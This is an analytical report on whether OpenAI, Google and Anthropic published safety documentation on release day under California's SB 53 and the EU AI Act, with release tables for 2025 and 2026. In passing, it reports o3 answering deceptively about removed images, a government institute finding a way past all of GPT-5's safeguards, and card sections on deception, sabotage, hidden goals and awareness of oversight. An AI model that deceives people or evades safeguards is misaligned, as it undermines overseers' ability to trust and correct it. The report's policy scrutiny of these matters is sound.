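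It is less clear how much California can verify. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. That is a serious weakness when checking a report's content, because readers can't tell whether a developer has left out an unwelcome result. It matters much less for timing, because anyone can compare a release date with a publication date, as journalists were doing in early 2025 without any law to help them. It is harder to establish whether a model without a report had passed 10^26 operations, because developers often don't disclose that number.

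Singer and colleagues concede that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluating models, but they still regard SB 53 as a "critical first step". One member of the writing group has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and one of the project's advisers now works at OpenAI. These connections give the group useful knowledge of how the law works in practice, and perhaps some reason to be patient with it.

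Newsom has since released recommendations that go further, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Under the recommendations, released on 18 November, the state would set baseline safety standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could also order the shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency. So far, these proposals have not changed what a developer must publish on release day. Illinois enacted a similar law in July 2026 that requires yearly outside audits, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

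### A private report and a public one

Both the EU and California require developers to report on a model's risks when they release it, but the reports are mostly for different readers. The EU report is meant to give a regulator enough detail to question the company's decision to release the model, while the California report is shorter and meant to be available to everyone on the day of release.

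| | Code of Practice: Model Report | Code of Practice: public summary | SB 53: transparency report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees it | AI Office | Public | Public |
| When it is due | By release on the EU market | No date; only where necessary for systemic risk | By deployment to outside users |
| Permitted delay | 15 business days, with an interim report | Not specified | None |
| Models | Systemic risk, normally above 10^25 operations | The same, minus "similarly safe or safer" models | Above 10^26 operations |
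| Developers | Signatories | Signatories | All frontier developers; risk summaries from large ones only |
| Duties apply from | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 | 1 January 2026 |

A regulator with the full Model Report can spot a badly designed test that a two-line summary would hide, but a hospital choosing a model can't see a report filed only with the regulator in Brussels. The hospital can read the Californian report, but it contains far less detail. SB 53 is much more relevant to documentation lag than the EU rules are.

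### What each rule predicts

If developers obey SB 53, every new model trained with more than 10^26 operations should, from 1 January 2026, have a public report by the first day outside customers can use it. Large developers' reports should also summarize catastrophic-risk assessments, so all their releases should be coded as same-day. The same timing should hold for previews and releases to paying subscribers. No entirely new model should be released with only its predecessor's document.

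The prediction is weaker for other releases. A smaller frontier developer could comply by publishing only the seven basic items, with no safety results. A faster or longer-thinking version of an existing model may need no new report, depending on the developer's own rule. Models below the threshold need no report. Gaps among these releases would be evidence of the law's limits, not of violations.

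SB 53 should also change some companies' behaviour more than others'. According to a press release from the California Senate office of Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, the law is meant to codify developers' voluntary commitments. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* similarly says that much of the law formalises what large companies already claim to do. Anthropic was already publishing cards with its models in early 2025, so another on-time card from Anthropic in 2026 is weak evidence that SB 53 changed anything. Releases of the kind that OpenAI and Google had previously documented late are a better test of the law's effect.

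Under the EU rules, we would expect signatories to send Model Reports to the AI Office when they release new models in Europe from 2 August 2025. Outsiders mostly can't observe this, and the rules support no comparable prediction about public documents. They could still affect public documents indirectly. A company that has to justify its release decision to a regulator by launch day has already done much of the work for a system card, and would find it harder to claim that its tests were unfinished. If this effect is large, signatories should have become more punctual in publishing system cards from August 2025, or from August 2026 if the threat of fines was necessary.

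The timing of the two laws makes their effects difficult to separate. Newsom signed SB 53 more than three months before it took effect, so a company that improved its publication timing in late 2025 might have been responding to the EU rules or preparing for California's. When the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, SB 53 had already applied to the largest models for seven months. An EU effect would be easiest to detect in models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, which come under the EU rules but not California's. It would help if developers identified these models.

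## August to December 2025: EU duties in force, without fines

From 2 August 2025, the AI Act's duties applied to new models, but the Commission could not yet fine anyone. SB 53 would not take effect until January 2026. OpenAI and Google each released a new flagship model during these five months, and neither company is known to have published a safety document late.

| Release (2025) | First outside access | First safety document | Code | EU duties mentioned? |
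|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 August | 1 August | Same-day (probable) | None found |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.1 | August | Day unconfirmed | Not coded | – |
| OpenAI GPT-5, including GPT-5 Pro | 7 August | 7 August | Same-day | No |
| OpenAI GPT-5-Codex | September | 15 September (addendum) | Same-day (probable) | No |
| Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September | Day unconfirmed | Not coded | – |
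| OpenAI GPT-5.1 | November | 12 November (addendum) | Same-day (probable) | – |
| Google Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November | 18 November | Same-day | Not in the model card |
| OpenAI GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November | 18 November | Same-day (probable) | None found |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.5 | November | Day unconfirmed | Not coded | – |
| Google Gemini 3 Deep Think | After 18 November | Undated addition to Gemini 3 Pro's card | Lag unknown | – |
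| OpenAI GPT-5.2 | December | 11 December (update) | Same-day (probable) | – |
| OpenAI GPT-5.2-Codex | December | 18 December (addendum) | Same-day (probable) | – |

A dash means that the point is unconfirmed. The table leaves out smaller models and some intermediate coding models, such as GPT-5.1-Codex.

The release dates for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are the most certain. For OpenAI's later releases, *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, gives only the month, but that is enough to calculate the longest possible delay for each document. If OpenAI had released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on November 1, its card would have been 17 days late. The maximum delays for the other four releases are between 10 and 17 days. All of these are shorter than the delays for deep research and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Same-day publication is much more likely, because OpenAI wrote these documents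 as launch material.

Anthropic had a good record of publishing its cards with its models in the spring, so it probably did so again, but confirming this would require publication dates. In a later comparison of the companies' documents, the Future of Life Institute cites 65 pages of the Claude Sonnet 4.5 card on whether the model deceives people, pursues hidden goals or sabotages safeguards. The institute had counted 29 pages on similar questions in the Claude 4 card.

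### One day before the duties began

Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think is dated 1 August, the day before the AI Act's duties began. Models on the EU market by 2 August have until August 2027 to comply, so launching a day early could have given Google two extra years, if Deep Think counts as a separate model and Europeans could use it at once. There is no sign that Google chose the date for this reason, and it published its framework results immediately.

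Those results were more worrying than the ones Google had published late in the spring. Google wrote that Deep Think could help with some stages of some attacks using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Google needed further study to decide whether the model had reached the critical capability level. In the meantime, it released the model with extra safeguards, which it had justified in an internal safety case. It settled the question only in November, in the Gemini 3 Pro framework report.

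Users therefore learned on the first day that Google had not settled an important question, which is much better than learning it three weeks later. The card came out on 1 August, the day before the EU duties took effect, so Google had become more punctual before the law required anything of it. Google may have been preparing for the deadline, though, so the timing doesn't rule out an EU effect.

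### GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August (*The Mathematician's Assistant*, 2025), five days after the EU duties began. GPT-5 combines a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chooses between them. OpenAI published the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) the same day, with safety results for both main models and, in an appendix, for smaller versions.

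GPT-5's fast model was worse than GPT-4o, which it replaced, at avoiding threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content. Both differences were statistically significant, though OpenAI judged the sexual content to be of low severity. The reasoning model, however, was considerably more honest than o3. When OpenAI asked about images it had removed, o3 gave deceptive answers 87% of the time and the GPT-5 model did so 9% of the time.

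OpenAI also rated the reasoning model as high risk for biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. The rating was mainly a precaution to prepare for more capable versions.

The card includes findings from several named outside groups. The UK AI Security Institute found a way past all of OpenAI's safeguards, and OpenAI was still fixing the flaw when it published the card. METR, a non-profit that tests whether AI systems could cause catastrophes by acting autonomously, spent three weeks evaluating the model and thought such catastrophes were unlikely.

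METR was looking for dangers that could arise while OpenAI used the model internally or if someone stole it. It cautioned that if it had found a serious risk of this kind, the best time to act would have passed before it received access. Although a card published on the day of release is early enough for customers, it is late for anyone worried about what happens inside the company before then.

The card also leaves some doubt about exactly which model it describes. *Silent Updates* (2026), a study of how companies document changes after release, points out that OpenAI names only "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Software developers use dated versions such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the card doesn't link the test results to any of them. OpenAI did date a change to the card itself, labelling a new section on monitoring the model's written reasoning as added in April 2026.

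GPT-5 Pro is the GPT-5 reasoning model with a setting that uses extra computing power to work on a question in parallel. OpenAI had released its predecessor, o3-pro, with only o3's old system card. For GPT-5 Pro, OpenAI treated the standard model's safety results as "strong proxies", except in biology, where the standard model was already near the high-risk threshold and OpenAI tested Pro separately. It also treated both the standard model and Pro as high risk in biology and applied the same automated monitoring to all Pro traffic.

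The proxy argument is convincing for ordinary refusals, since the two settings share the same training. It is weaker for hacking. In OpenAI's tests on simulated computer networks, a smaller model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, did noticeably better than the full-sized one. With hints, the smaller model became the first OpenAI model to complete an attack on a mock online retailer. OpenAI said the larger model probably did worse because it typically worked for a shorter time. If so, extra computation might also improve Pro's hacking scores, but OpenAI mentions no separate hacking tests of Pro.

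In OpenAI's defence, its main hacking measure already gives a model credit if any of 12 attempts succeeds, which captures some of the benefit of extra computation. OpenAI also published its reasoning and Pro's biology results on launch day, neither of which o3-pro's users had received. In its card for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, OpenAI again treats the standard results as proxies for Pro and tests Pro separately where it thinks the setting could materially change the risk.

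GPT-5's card is weak evidence that the EU rules changed OpenAI's behavior. OpenAI had already published same-day cards for GPT-4.5, o3 and ChatGPT agent, and it would probably have done the same for its biggest release of the year even without the rules. Its smaller updates are better evidence, because the releases it left undocumented in the spring were smaller updates.

### How an addendum works

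OpenAI documented most of its later 2025 releases with short addenda or updates to an earlier card. In an addendum, the company reports new results from any tests it has rerun and refers readers to the earlier card for the rest.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025) is a typical example. It is seven pages long and covers GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 with further training in programming. OpenAI tested the model on eleven categories of prohibited content and on attempts to get around its safeguards. In other tests, the model refused all requests for malicious software and ignored 98% of attacks that hid instructions in code or web pages.

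For biology, OpenAI relied on the assessment and safeguards described in the GPT-5 card. It wrote that GPT-5-Codex had improved significantly on its hacking tests but remained below the high-risk threshold. It gave no scores, so readers could not tell how much the model had improved or how close it was to the threshold. This omission is serious because the model was built to write software.

Even so, an addendum of this kind should count as a document about the new model, because it contains measurements of that model, which can differ a lot from its predecessor's. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes the safeguards as "largely the same" as GPT-5's, but also includes new tests of how the models respond to signs of psychosis, mania or unhealthy emotional dependence. A month later, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced GPT-5.2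 with new results.

OpenAI scored the models on difficult conversations, with 1 meaning that none of the answers broke its rules:

| Version | Test | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant | Mental health | 0.883 | 0.995 |
| Instant | Hate | 0.897 | 0.802 |
| Thinking | Mental health | 0.684 | 0.915 |
| Thinking | Hate | 0.824 | 0.923 |

Someone relying on the GPT-5.1 results would have underestimated how well GPT-5.2 Thinking handles a mental health crisis and overestimated how well GPT-5.2 Instant handles hateful content. The "predecessor's document only" code therefore doesn't fit these releases.

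It may fit the Pro versions of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which *Beyond Passing Tests* lists for November and December. OpenAI names only the Instant and Thinking versions when it introduces the two documents. Pro users may therefore have had to rely on the proxy argument again, this time without separate biology results.

Addenda also become hard to follow when they accumulate. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* (2025) covers GPT-5.2-Codex. The GPT-5.2 card refers readers to the cards for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5, and the GPT-5 card refers them to the ChatGPT agent card for how someone might misuse the model in biology. A careful reader of the December addendum might therefore need to open four other documents, which would be difficult to use together even if each were published on time.

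OpenAI did write a full card for one coding model in this period. The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) calls the model the most capable at hacking that the company had deployed, and OpenAI expected its models to cross the high-risk threshold for cybersecurity soon. This time, it explained its three hacking tests and their weaknesses at length. OpenAI seems to have written more when it thought the risk was close to the threshold. That is sensible, but GPT-5-Codex's users would have benefited from the same detail two months earlier.

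Google used a similar shortcut for a smaller model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* has new results on harmful content, but relies on Gemini 3 Pro's framework tests because Flash is less capable overall. Relying on a stronger model's tests is usually safe, but a model that is weaker overall can still be better at one dangerous task, as the surprising hacking results for GPT-5's mini model show.

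### Gemini 3 Pro

Google, which had been late with safety documents for Gemini 2.5 Pro, published a model card and a separate framework report for Gemini 3 Pro on the day of release.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| First outside access | 25 March 2025 | 18 November 2025 |
| First model card | 22 days later | Same day |
| First framework results | Up to 45 days later | Same day |
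| Longer report | Technical report, 84 days later | Framework report, same day |

Both Gemini 3 Pro documents are dated only by month, but the model card was ready by 18 November, when Google briefly posted it before the official launch. The best evidence for the framework report's timing is a launch-day article in The Stack, a technology publication, which links to the report and discusses its biology and chemistry findings. A reader commenting on a review by the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Google had provided the safety results with the release "rather than a month later".

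Google also evidently dropped its argument from the spring that the full report on a preview could wait for general availability. It published a long framework report at launch, even though Google DeepMind calls the model tested for that report "Gemini 3 Pro Preview" in the Gemini 3 Flash card.

The documents were better as well as earlier. Google described in the framework report how it had studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years, asked experts what each stage had cost, and considered how far AI could reduce those costs. Unlike a row in a table, this explanation gives readers some idea of why a score on a hacking test should matter.

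Google had also revised its safety framework on 22 September, eight weeks before the launch, which makes one result harder to interpret. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Gemini 3 Pro did not, although it did significantly better than Deep Think on a set of biology questions. Google explained that the new framework measures the additional harm expected in the real world, while the old one focused on what the model could do. The new measure may be better, but the lower rating doesn't mean that Gemini 3 Pro was less capable in biology.

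Outside testing remained the weakest part. Google summarised what outside groups had found, including their view that the model's potential for radiological and nuclear misuse was "moderate", but referred to them there only as "third party evaluator(s)". The commenter on Mowshowitz's review complained that readers could not tell whether the testers were reputable, or ask them whether they agreed with Google's account. OpenAI had named its main outside testers in the GPT-5 card three months earlier, and in August the British lawmakers had asked Google to do the same.

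Google released Deep Think mode after Gemini 3 Pro. The Stack reported on the model's launch day that Google was still testing the mode for safety and planned to release it within weeks. Critics had wanted Google to test before releasing in the spring. But Google did not date the Deep Think safety results it added to the Gemini 3 Pro card, so users can't tell whether it published them before or after it released the mode.

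### Traces of the EU rules

OpenAI doesn't mention the AI Act or the Code of Practice in the GPT-5 card or the GPT-5-Codex addendum, and Google doesn't mention them in Gemini 3 Pro's model card. This is only weak evidence that the rules had no effect, because the report due under the Code goes to the AI Office, and a company doesn't have to explain publicly why it also published a system card.

The wording of Google's documents suggests that the rules had some influence. The Gemini 3 Pro card has a new section on distribution, which was absent from the Deep Think card of 1 August. In it, Google lists the products and services that offer the model, gives the terms of use for each, and writes that "downstream providers" can use the model without any special hardware or software. "Downstream provider" is the AI Act's term for a business that builds someone else's model into its own product.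 The Act requires developers to tell these businesses, among other things, how they distribute the model and how it works with outside hardware and software.

In the framework report, Google also refers to its "systemic risk assessment", another phrase from the EU rules. Google's staff probably consulted those rules when they prepared the documents. California's SB 53 could explain part of the change, since Newsom had signed it seven weeks before the launch and it requires a release date, intended uses and restrictions, which the card also gives. But SB 53 does not require developers to state distribution channels or hardware requirements.

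These traces are better evidence about what Google included than about when it published. Google needed much of this information for European regulators and customers by launch day, so publishing it at the same time would have taken little extra work. But the EU rules also allowed Google to send them the documents privately and publish later.

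## January to July 2026: the first releases under California's law

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Over the next seven months, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made eight major releases whose dates are firm enough to code. Six had, or very probably had, a safety document on the first day. Both exceptions were versions that use more computing power on each answer. Google's upgraded Deep Think mode had no safety document for seven days, and OpenAI published a card for GPT-5.4 Thinking but none for the stronger GPT-5.4 Pro.

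| Release (2026) | First outside access | First safety document | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February | Within days at most | Same-day (probable) |
| OpenAI GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February | 5 February | Same-day |
| Google Gemini 3 Deep Think (upgrade) | 12 February | 19 February, in Gemini 3.1 Pro's card | Late, 7 days |
| Google Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February | 19 February | Same-day |
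| OpenAI GPT-5.4 Thinking | 5 March | 5 March | Same-day |
| OpenAI GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March | Only GPT-5.4 Thinking's card | Predecessor's document only |
| Anthropic Claude Mythos Preview | No general release | By late April | Not coded |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7 | By late April | By late April | Not coded |
| OpenAI GPT-5.5, including Pro | April | April | Same-day (probable) |
| Google Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May | 19 May | Same-day |
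| Anthropic Claude Fable 5 | June | Day unconfirmed | Not coded |
| OpenAI GPT-5.6 | June (preview) | Day unconfirmed | Not coded |
| Google Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | Announced 21 July, access unconfirmed | None found | Not coded |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5 | July | Day unconfirmed | Not coded |

Four of the six uncoded releases are Anthropic's, so its good record in this period is based more on reputation than on dates. Timing for GPT-5.6 is measured from the June preview, so a card published only with the general release in July would count as late.

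Google's dates are more reliable. Google DeepMind lists the Gemini 3.1 Pro card as last updated on 19 February and the Gemini 3.5 Flash card on 19 May, the days it launched the two models. A card last updated on launch day must have existed by then, so neither card was late.

### The Deep Think upgrade

On 12 February, Google released a much stronger version of Deep Think, its longer-thinking mode, to Google AI Ultra subscribers. It also offered the mode through its API for the first time, to selected researchers, engineers and companies. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

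Google did publish a document about the upgrade, Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026), which explains how the company ran its benchmarks and reports gold-medal-level results on the theory problems from the 2025 international physics and chemistry olympiads. It contains no safety results and does not report whether Google checked if the new mode's chemistry ability could help someone build a weapon.

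The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. According to Brittney Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

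The first answer had some basis. In Gemini 3 Pro's model card, Google describes Deep Think as an optional setting of that model and reports safety tests in that mode, but those tests were of the earlier version.

A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own card, which cast doubt on the first answer. Gallagher thinks the release suggests that the upgraded Deep Think was already running on the new model. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, states it as a fact. The scores support them. Gemini 3.1 Pro gets 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2 without Deep Think, so 46 of the 53.5 points between Gemini 3 Pro and the upgraded mode could have come from the new model and only 7.5 from the extra thinking. It would be odd for Google to have reached 84.6% with the old model a week before releasing a new one that comes close without Deep Think.

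Deep Think's code in the table depends on which model it was running on. If it was Gemini 3.1 Pro, that model's card covers Deep Think and came seven days late. The card was then also seven days late for Gemini 3.1 Pro itself, since subscribers were already using the model under another name. If Google's first answer was right, the upgrade had only its predecessor's document. "Late, 7 days" seems much more likely.

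The results, when published, were mostly reassuring. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a full evaluation against the company's safety framework, run mainly in Deep Think mode. The model was better at hacking than Gemini 3 Pro but stayed below the critical level. Accounting for the extra computation, it performed considerably worse with Deep Think than without it. Google also found that the model could give accurate and usable information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but that its instructions for the critical stages were not complete enough.

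Google's model sped up a script for retraining a language model from 300 seconds to 47, half the running time of the human reference solution. It also succeeded almost every time on three tests of whether a model understands its own situation, including one about how often it is being overseen. According to Google, no other model had solved those three consistently. Google still placed the model below the alert threshold for this risk because its results on other tests were uneven.

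Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, thought critics of the launch were overlooking the main issue. Mowshowitz quotes him as arguing that a model's ability now depends on how much computation it uses to answer, and that anyone willing to build a system around a model and pay for more computation could already exceed Deep Think. He thought developers should test how each model would perform with, say, $1,000 of computation per problem. If they did, he argued, releasing a longer-thinking mode would change little.

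Brown's argument about how to test is a good one, but it does little to justify publishing nothing. Mowshowitz replied that if Google's method was no better than what outsiders could build, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro that way at the start, and if the method was better, it needed its own tests. He added that making an expensive technique easy to buy also gives malicious users something they didn't have. At the time of this exchange, people still believed that Deep Think was running on the old model, so Brown's defence may not apply.

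Whether Google missed a legal deadline is uncertain. A paid subscription counts as deployment under SB 53, so if the model behind Deep Think was new and had taken more than 10^26 operations to train, Google owed a transparency report on 12 February. Google has not given the training total in the model's card. If the model was a modified Gemini 3 Pro, a report was due only if the change was "substantial", a term the statute leaves each large developer to define. According to Gallagher, Google promised in its framework at the time to run evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". More than doubling a reasoning score would seem to qualify. Mowshowitz reports that Google eventually said the framework did not require new tests, but that it had run some anyway and would share them shortly.

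Two months later, on 17 April, Google changed the rule in version 3.1 of the policy, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). A later version of a model now needs another full assessment if it has meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance, and Google also believes the improvement could materially undermine its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. The wording Gallagher quotes from the earlier version requires only the new capabilities or better performance.

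The second condition resembles the test in the EU's Code of Practice for updating a Model Report. It is defensible, since a model can improve a lot at geometry without becoming more dangerous. Google also commits to checking for material changes in capability after each further round of training, sometimes with short versions of its danger tests. But under the new rule, an outsider can no longer tell whether a new assessment was due by comparing two benchmark scores. That now depends on Google's view of the risk, and the public can't see the checks it bases that view on.

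### GPT-5.4 Pro

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March. It advertised separate capability scores for Pro, but the system card released with them covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking.

OpenAI has given no known reason specific to GPT-5.4 Pro. Its standing explanation, given for o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro, is that the standard model's safety results are good proxies for the Pro version's, though it had tested GPT-5 Pro separately on biology.

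By March, skipping that test was a little easier to defend, because OpenAI was already treating its recent models as high risk in biology and applying the matching safeguards. A higher score for Pro would have changed OpenAI's obligations only if the model had reached the next level, "critical", which has a much higher threshold.

Leaving Pro out also made the next release harder to interpret. In his review of the GPT-5.5 card, Mowshowitz noticed that Pro often did much better than the standard model, but the only GPT-5.4 model on the charts was GPT-5.4 Thinking. Readers therefore couldn't tell how far OpenAI's strongest product had advanced in dangerous skills since March. The large gaps between Pro and the standard model also make the proxy argument less convincing for capability tests.

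OpenAI probably complied with SB 53, because the law requires a report on a new frontier model and GPT-5.4 Thinking's card covers the model that both Thinking and Pro use. A regulator could object only by arguing that extra computation makes Pro a "substantially modified version", a term that OpenAI defines for itself. A developer can therefore apparently meet California's release-day deadline without publishing separate test results for the strongest version it sells.

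### Gemini 3.5 Flash

Google announced Gemini 3.5 Flash at its I/O conference on 19 May and made it generally available the same day. "Flash" had been Google's name for its smaller, cheaper models, which the earlier tables leave out. This table includes Gemini 3.5 Flash because Google called it its "strongest agentic and coding model yet", in a post quoted in Neowin's *Google announces Gemini 3.5 Flash, its "strongest" coding model yet* (2026). Agentic here means working through long tasks with tools and little supervision. The larger Gemini 3.5 Pro was due in June but was still not publicly available when the next Flash models came out in July, as The Decoder reported in *Google ships three new Gemini Flash models*.

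Gemini 3.5 Flash counts as a same-day release because Google's index dates its safety card to launch day. *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed*, a newsletter article on the model, also cites the card. *Model Drop* (2026), another newsletter's review of the release, says that Google published no safety card and set no date for one, and warns businesses that the missing card could be a regulatory "dealbreaker", but the index is better evidence. The reviewer may have looked before the card went up, or may have wanted something fuller. He also faults Google for not giving "Preparedness Framework classifications", which are OpenAI's ratings.

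Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) reports new automated tests of harmful content, in which violations in text answers fell by 3.9 percentage points compared with Gemini 3 Flash, and briefly describes manual testing. For severe risks, Google relies on its tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro, explaining that this was its most generally capable model and that Flash had no material increase in dangerous capabilities. Google did run more tests for hacking, where earlier models had reached the alert threshold, and found Flash below the critical level, but it gave no scores. The launch post, Google's *Gemini 3.5*, adds only a general assurance that Google had followed its safety framework and strengthened its safeguards against cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction.

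Google had used the same shortcut for Gemini 3 Flash, which was less capable overall than the Pro model it relied on. The case is weaker here. In the web version of the card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), the company's own benchmark table has Flash ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro on most practical work and behind it on abstract reasoning:

| Test | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
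| Coding in a terminal (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 76.2% | 70.3% |
| Multi-step work with tools (MCP Atlas) | 83.6% | 78.2% |
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent v2) | 57.9% | 43.0% |
| Hard academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 40.2% | 44.4% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 72.1% | 77.1% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's results are a reasonable guide to whether Flash can provide more information about pathogens. They are less useful for judging whether Flash could speed up machine-learning research, because that work is largely coding and long tasks with tools, and Flash is better than Pro at both. Google may well have checked this before concluding that there was no material increase, but the card gives no figures from such a check.

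By July, Google DeepMind had not published a full framework report for Gemini 3.5 Flash or Gemini 3.1 Pro. In late July, its frontier safety page listed only one such report, for Gemini 3 Pro. A reader looking for how Google had tested Flash for severe risks would have gone from Flash's model card to Gemini 3.1 Pro's, and then to the report on Gemini 3 Pro, a model released six months before Flash.

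Google's documents were on time in 2026 but less detailed than in November 2025, before SB 53 applied. Mowshowitz called the summary in Gemini 3.1 Pro's card far better than nothing, but "rather unacceptable" for a model that could claim to be at the frontier. SB 53 allows this reduction because it requires only a summary.

Flash's card met the statute's deadline, whether or not the model's training had passed 10^26 operations, but its content is less clearly compliant. Large developers must describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the card doesn't mention any. Specialists from outside the development team tested the model by hand, but they seem to have been other Google staff. Google may have published the required information elsewhere.

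On 21 July, Google released two more small models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and its index dates both cards to that day. For severe risks, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026) again cites the tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is reasonable for a model that Google built for quick tasks such as translation. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* refers readers to the 3.5 Flash card for more on its limitations, which in turn refers them to the Gemini 3 Flash card.

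A third model announced that day, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, which Google specialised for finding software flaws, has no card in the index. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that, with its safety guardrails off, it did significantly better than the ordinary 3.5 and 3.6 Flash models at finding serious vulnerabilities in programs as complex as the Chrome and Safari browsers. Kevin Bankston had worried about this kind of specialised, undocumented model in 2025.

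Google may have had no duty to publish anything about the specialised model. According to The Decoder, the public version of Google's code-repair agent runs on the standard Gemini models, so few outsiders, if any, may have had the specialised one. If outsiders had it mainly to evaluate it, SB 53 required no report. If they were using it to secure their own products, Google would need to show that the model was below the threshold or not substantially modified. Either way, Google chose to publish the results that show the model is good at finding vulnerabilities. It had said that the ordinary 3.5 Flash was below the critical level for hacking, but it has published no such statement about the specialised version, which is better at hacking.

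### GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6

The first public complaint under SB 53 concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, although its system card was on time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) came out with the model on 5 February. This was the first model OpenAI treated as high risk for cybersecurity, and the first to pass the company's thresholds on all three of its hacking tests. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was dangerous enough for the rating, but couldn't rule it out.

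OpenAI's safety framework calls for special safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project accused the company of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without them, and so breaking a policy that SB 53 now obliges it to follow. OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the safeguards were meant only for models that can also work independently over long periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex could not, but conceded that it had no definitive way to measure this. It said it was confident it had complied with the law. The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

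The complaint shows how an on-time card helps critics examine a release, though it has no bearing on documentation lag. Gallagher points to a passage on page 29 of the card in which OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard, and the Midas Project made its accusation within days of the release. Google published no safety results for Deep Think that week, so critics had far less to examine. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who also disputed OpenAI's reading of its framework, complained after the Deep Think launch that it creates a bad incentive if companies that disclose risks face scrutiny while those that disclose nothing get "a free pass".

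Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day as GPT-5.3-Codex. Within days, Mowshowitz was on the second part of a detailed review of its system card (*Claude Opus 4.6*), so the card was almost certainly available at launch. He found that the UK AI Security Institute had only three working days to test an early version of the model, and apparently ten hours to test GPT-5.3-Codex manually. He argued that this was only enough time for limited automated tests.

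A developer that must publish on release day and doesn't want to delay the release has to fit outside testing into the time left. There is no evidence that SB 53 shortened these tests, and competition between two companies launching on the same day is at least as likely a cause. But a card published on release day after three days of outside testing isn't obviously better for the public than one published a week late after three weeks of testing.

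### Mythos Preview

Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview without offering the model to the general public. The card was out by late April, when Mowshowitz found OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 "stingy" by comparison.

Anthropic did not make Mythos Preview generally available, so the card counts as early when measured from general availability, but it may still have been legally required. If Anthropic let selected companies use the model for their own work, it probably had to publish a report under SB 53, just as it would for a model that anyone could buy. If outsiders only tested the model, the law's exception for evaluation would have applied, and Anthropic would not have had to publish anything. Outsiders may also have had access before the card appeared, so the table gives the release no code.

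The card was useful even to people who couldn't use the model. Mowshowitz could compare Mythos with GPT-5.5 because both companies had published safety documents. He considered Mythos "critical" in cybersecurity, the top level of OpenAI's scale, and GPT-5.5 one level below. A bank or hospital that relies on ordinary software has reason to care what such a model can do, since the few organisations with access, or a thief, could use it against everyone else.

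Under the April version of its framework, Google may skip a full assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a small number of trusted testers, if its internal governance body accepts the remaining risk. A company following that rule might have no assessment to publish, whereas Anthropic published a card for a model that most of the card's readers could not use.

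## Since August 2026: releases under active EU enforcement

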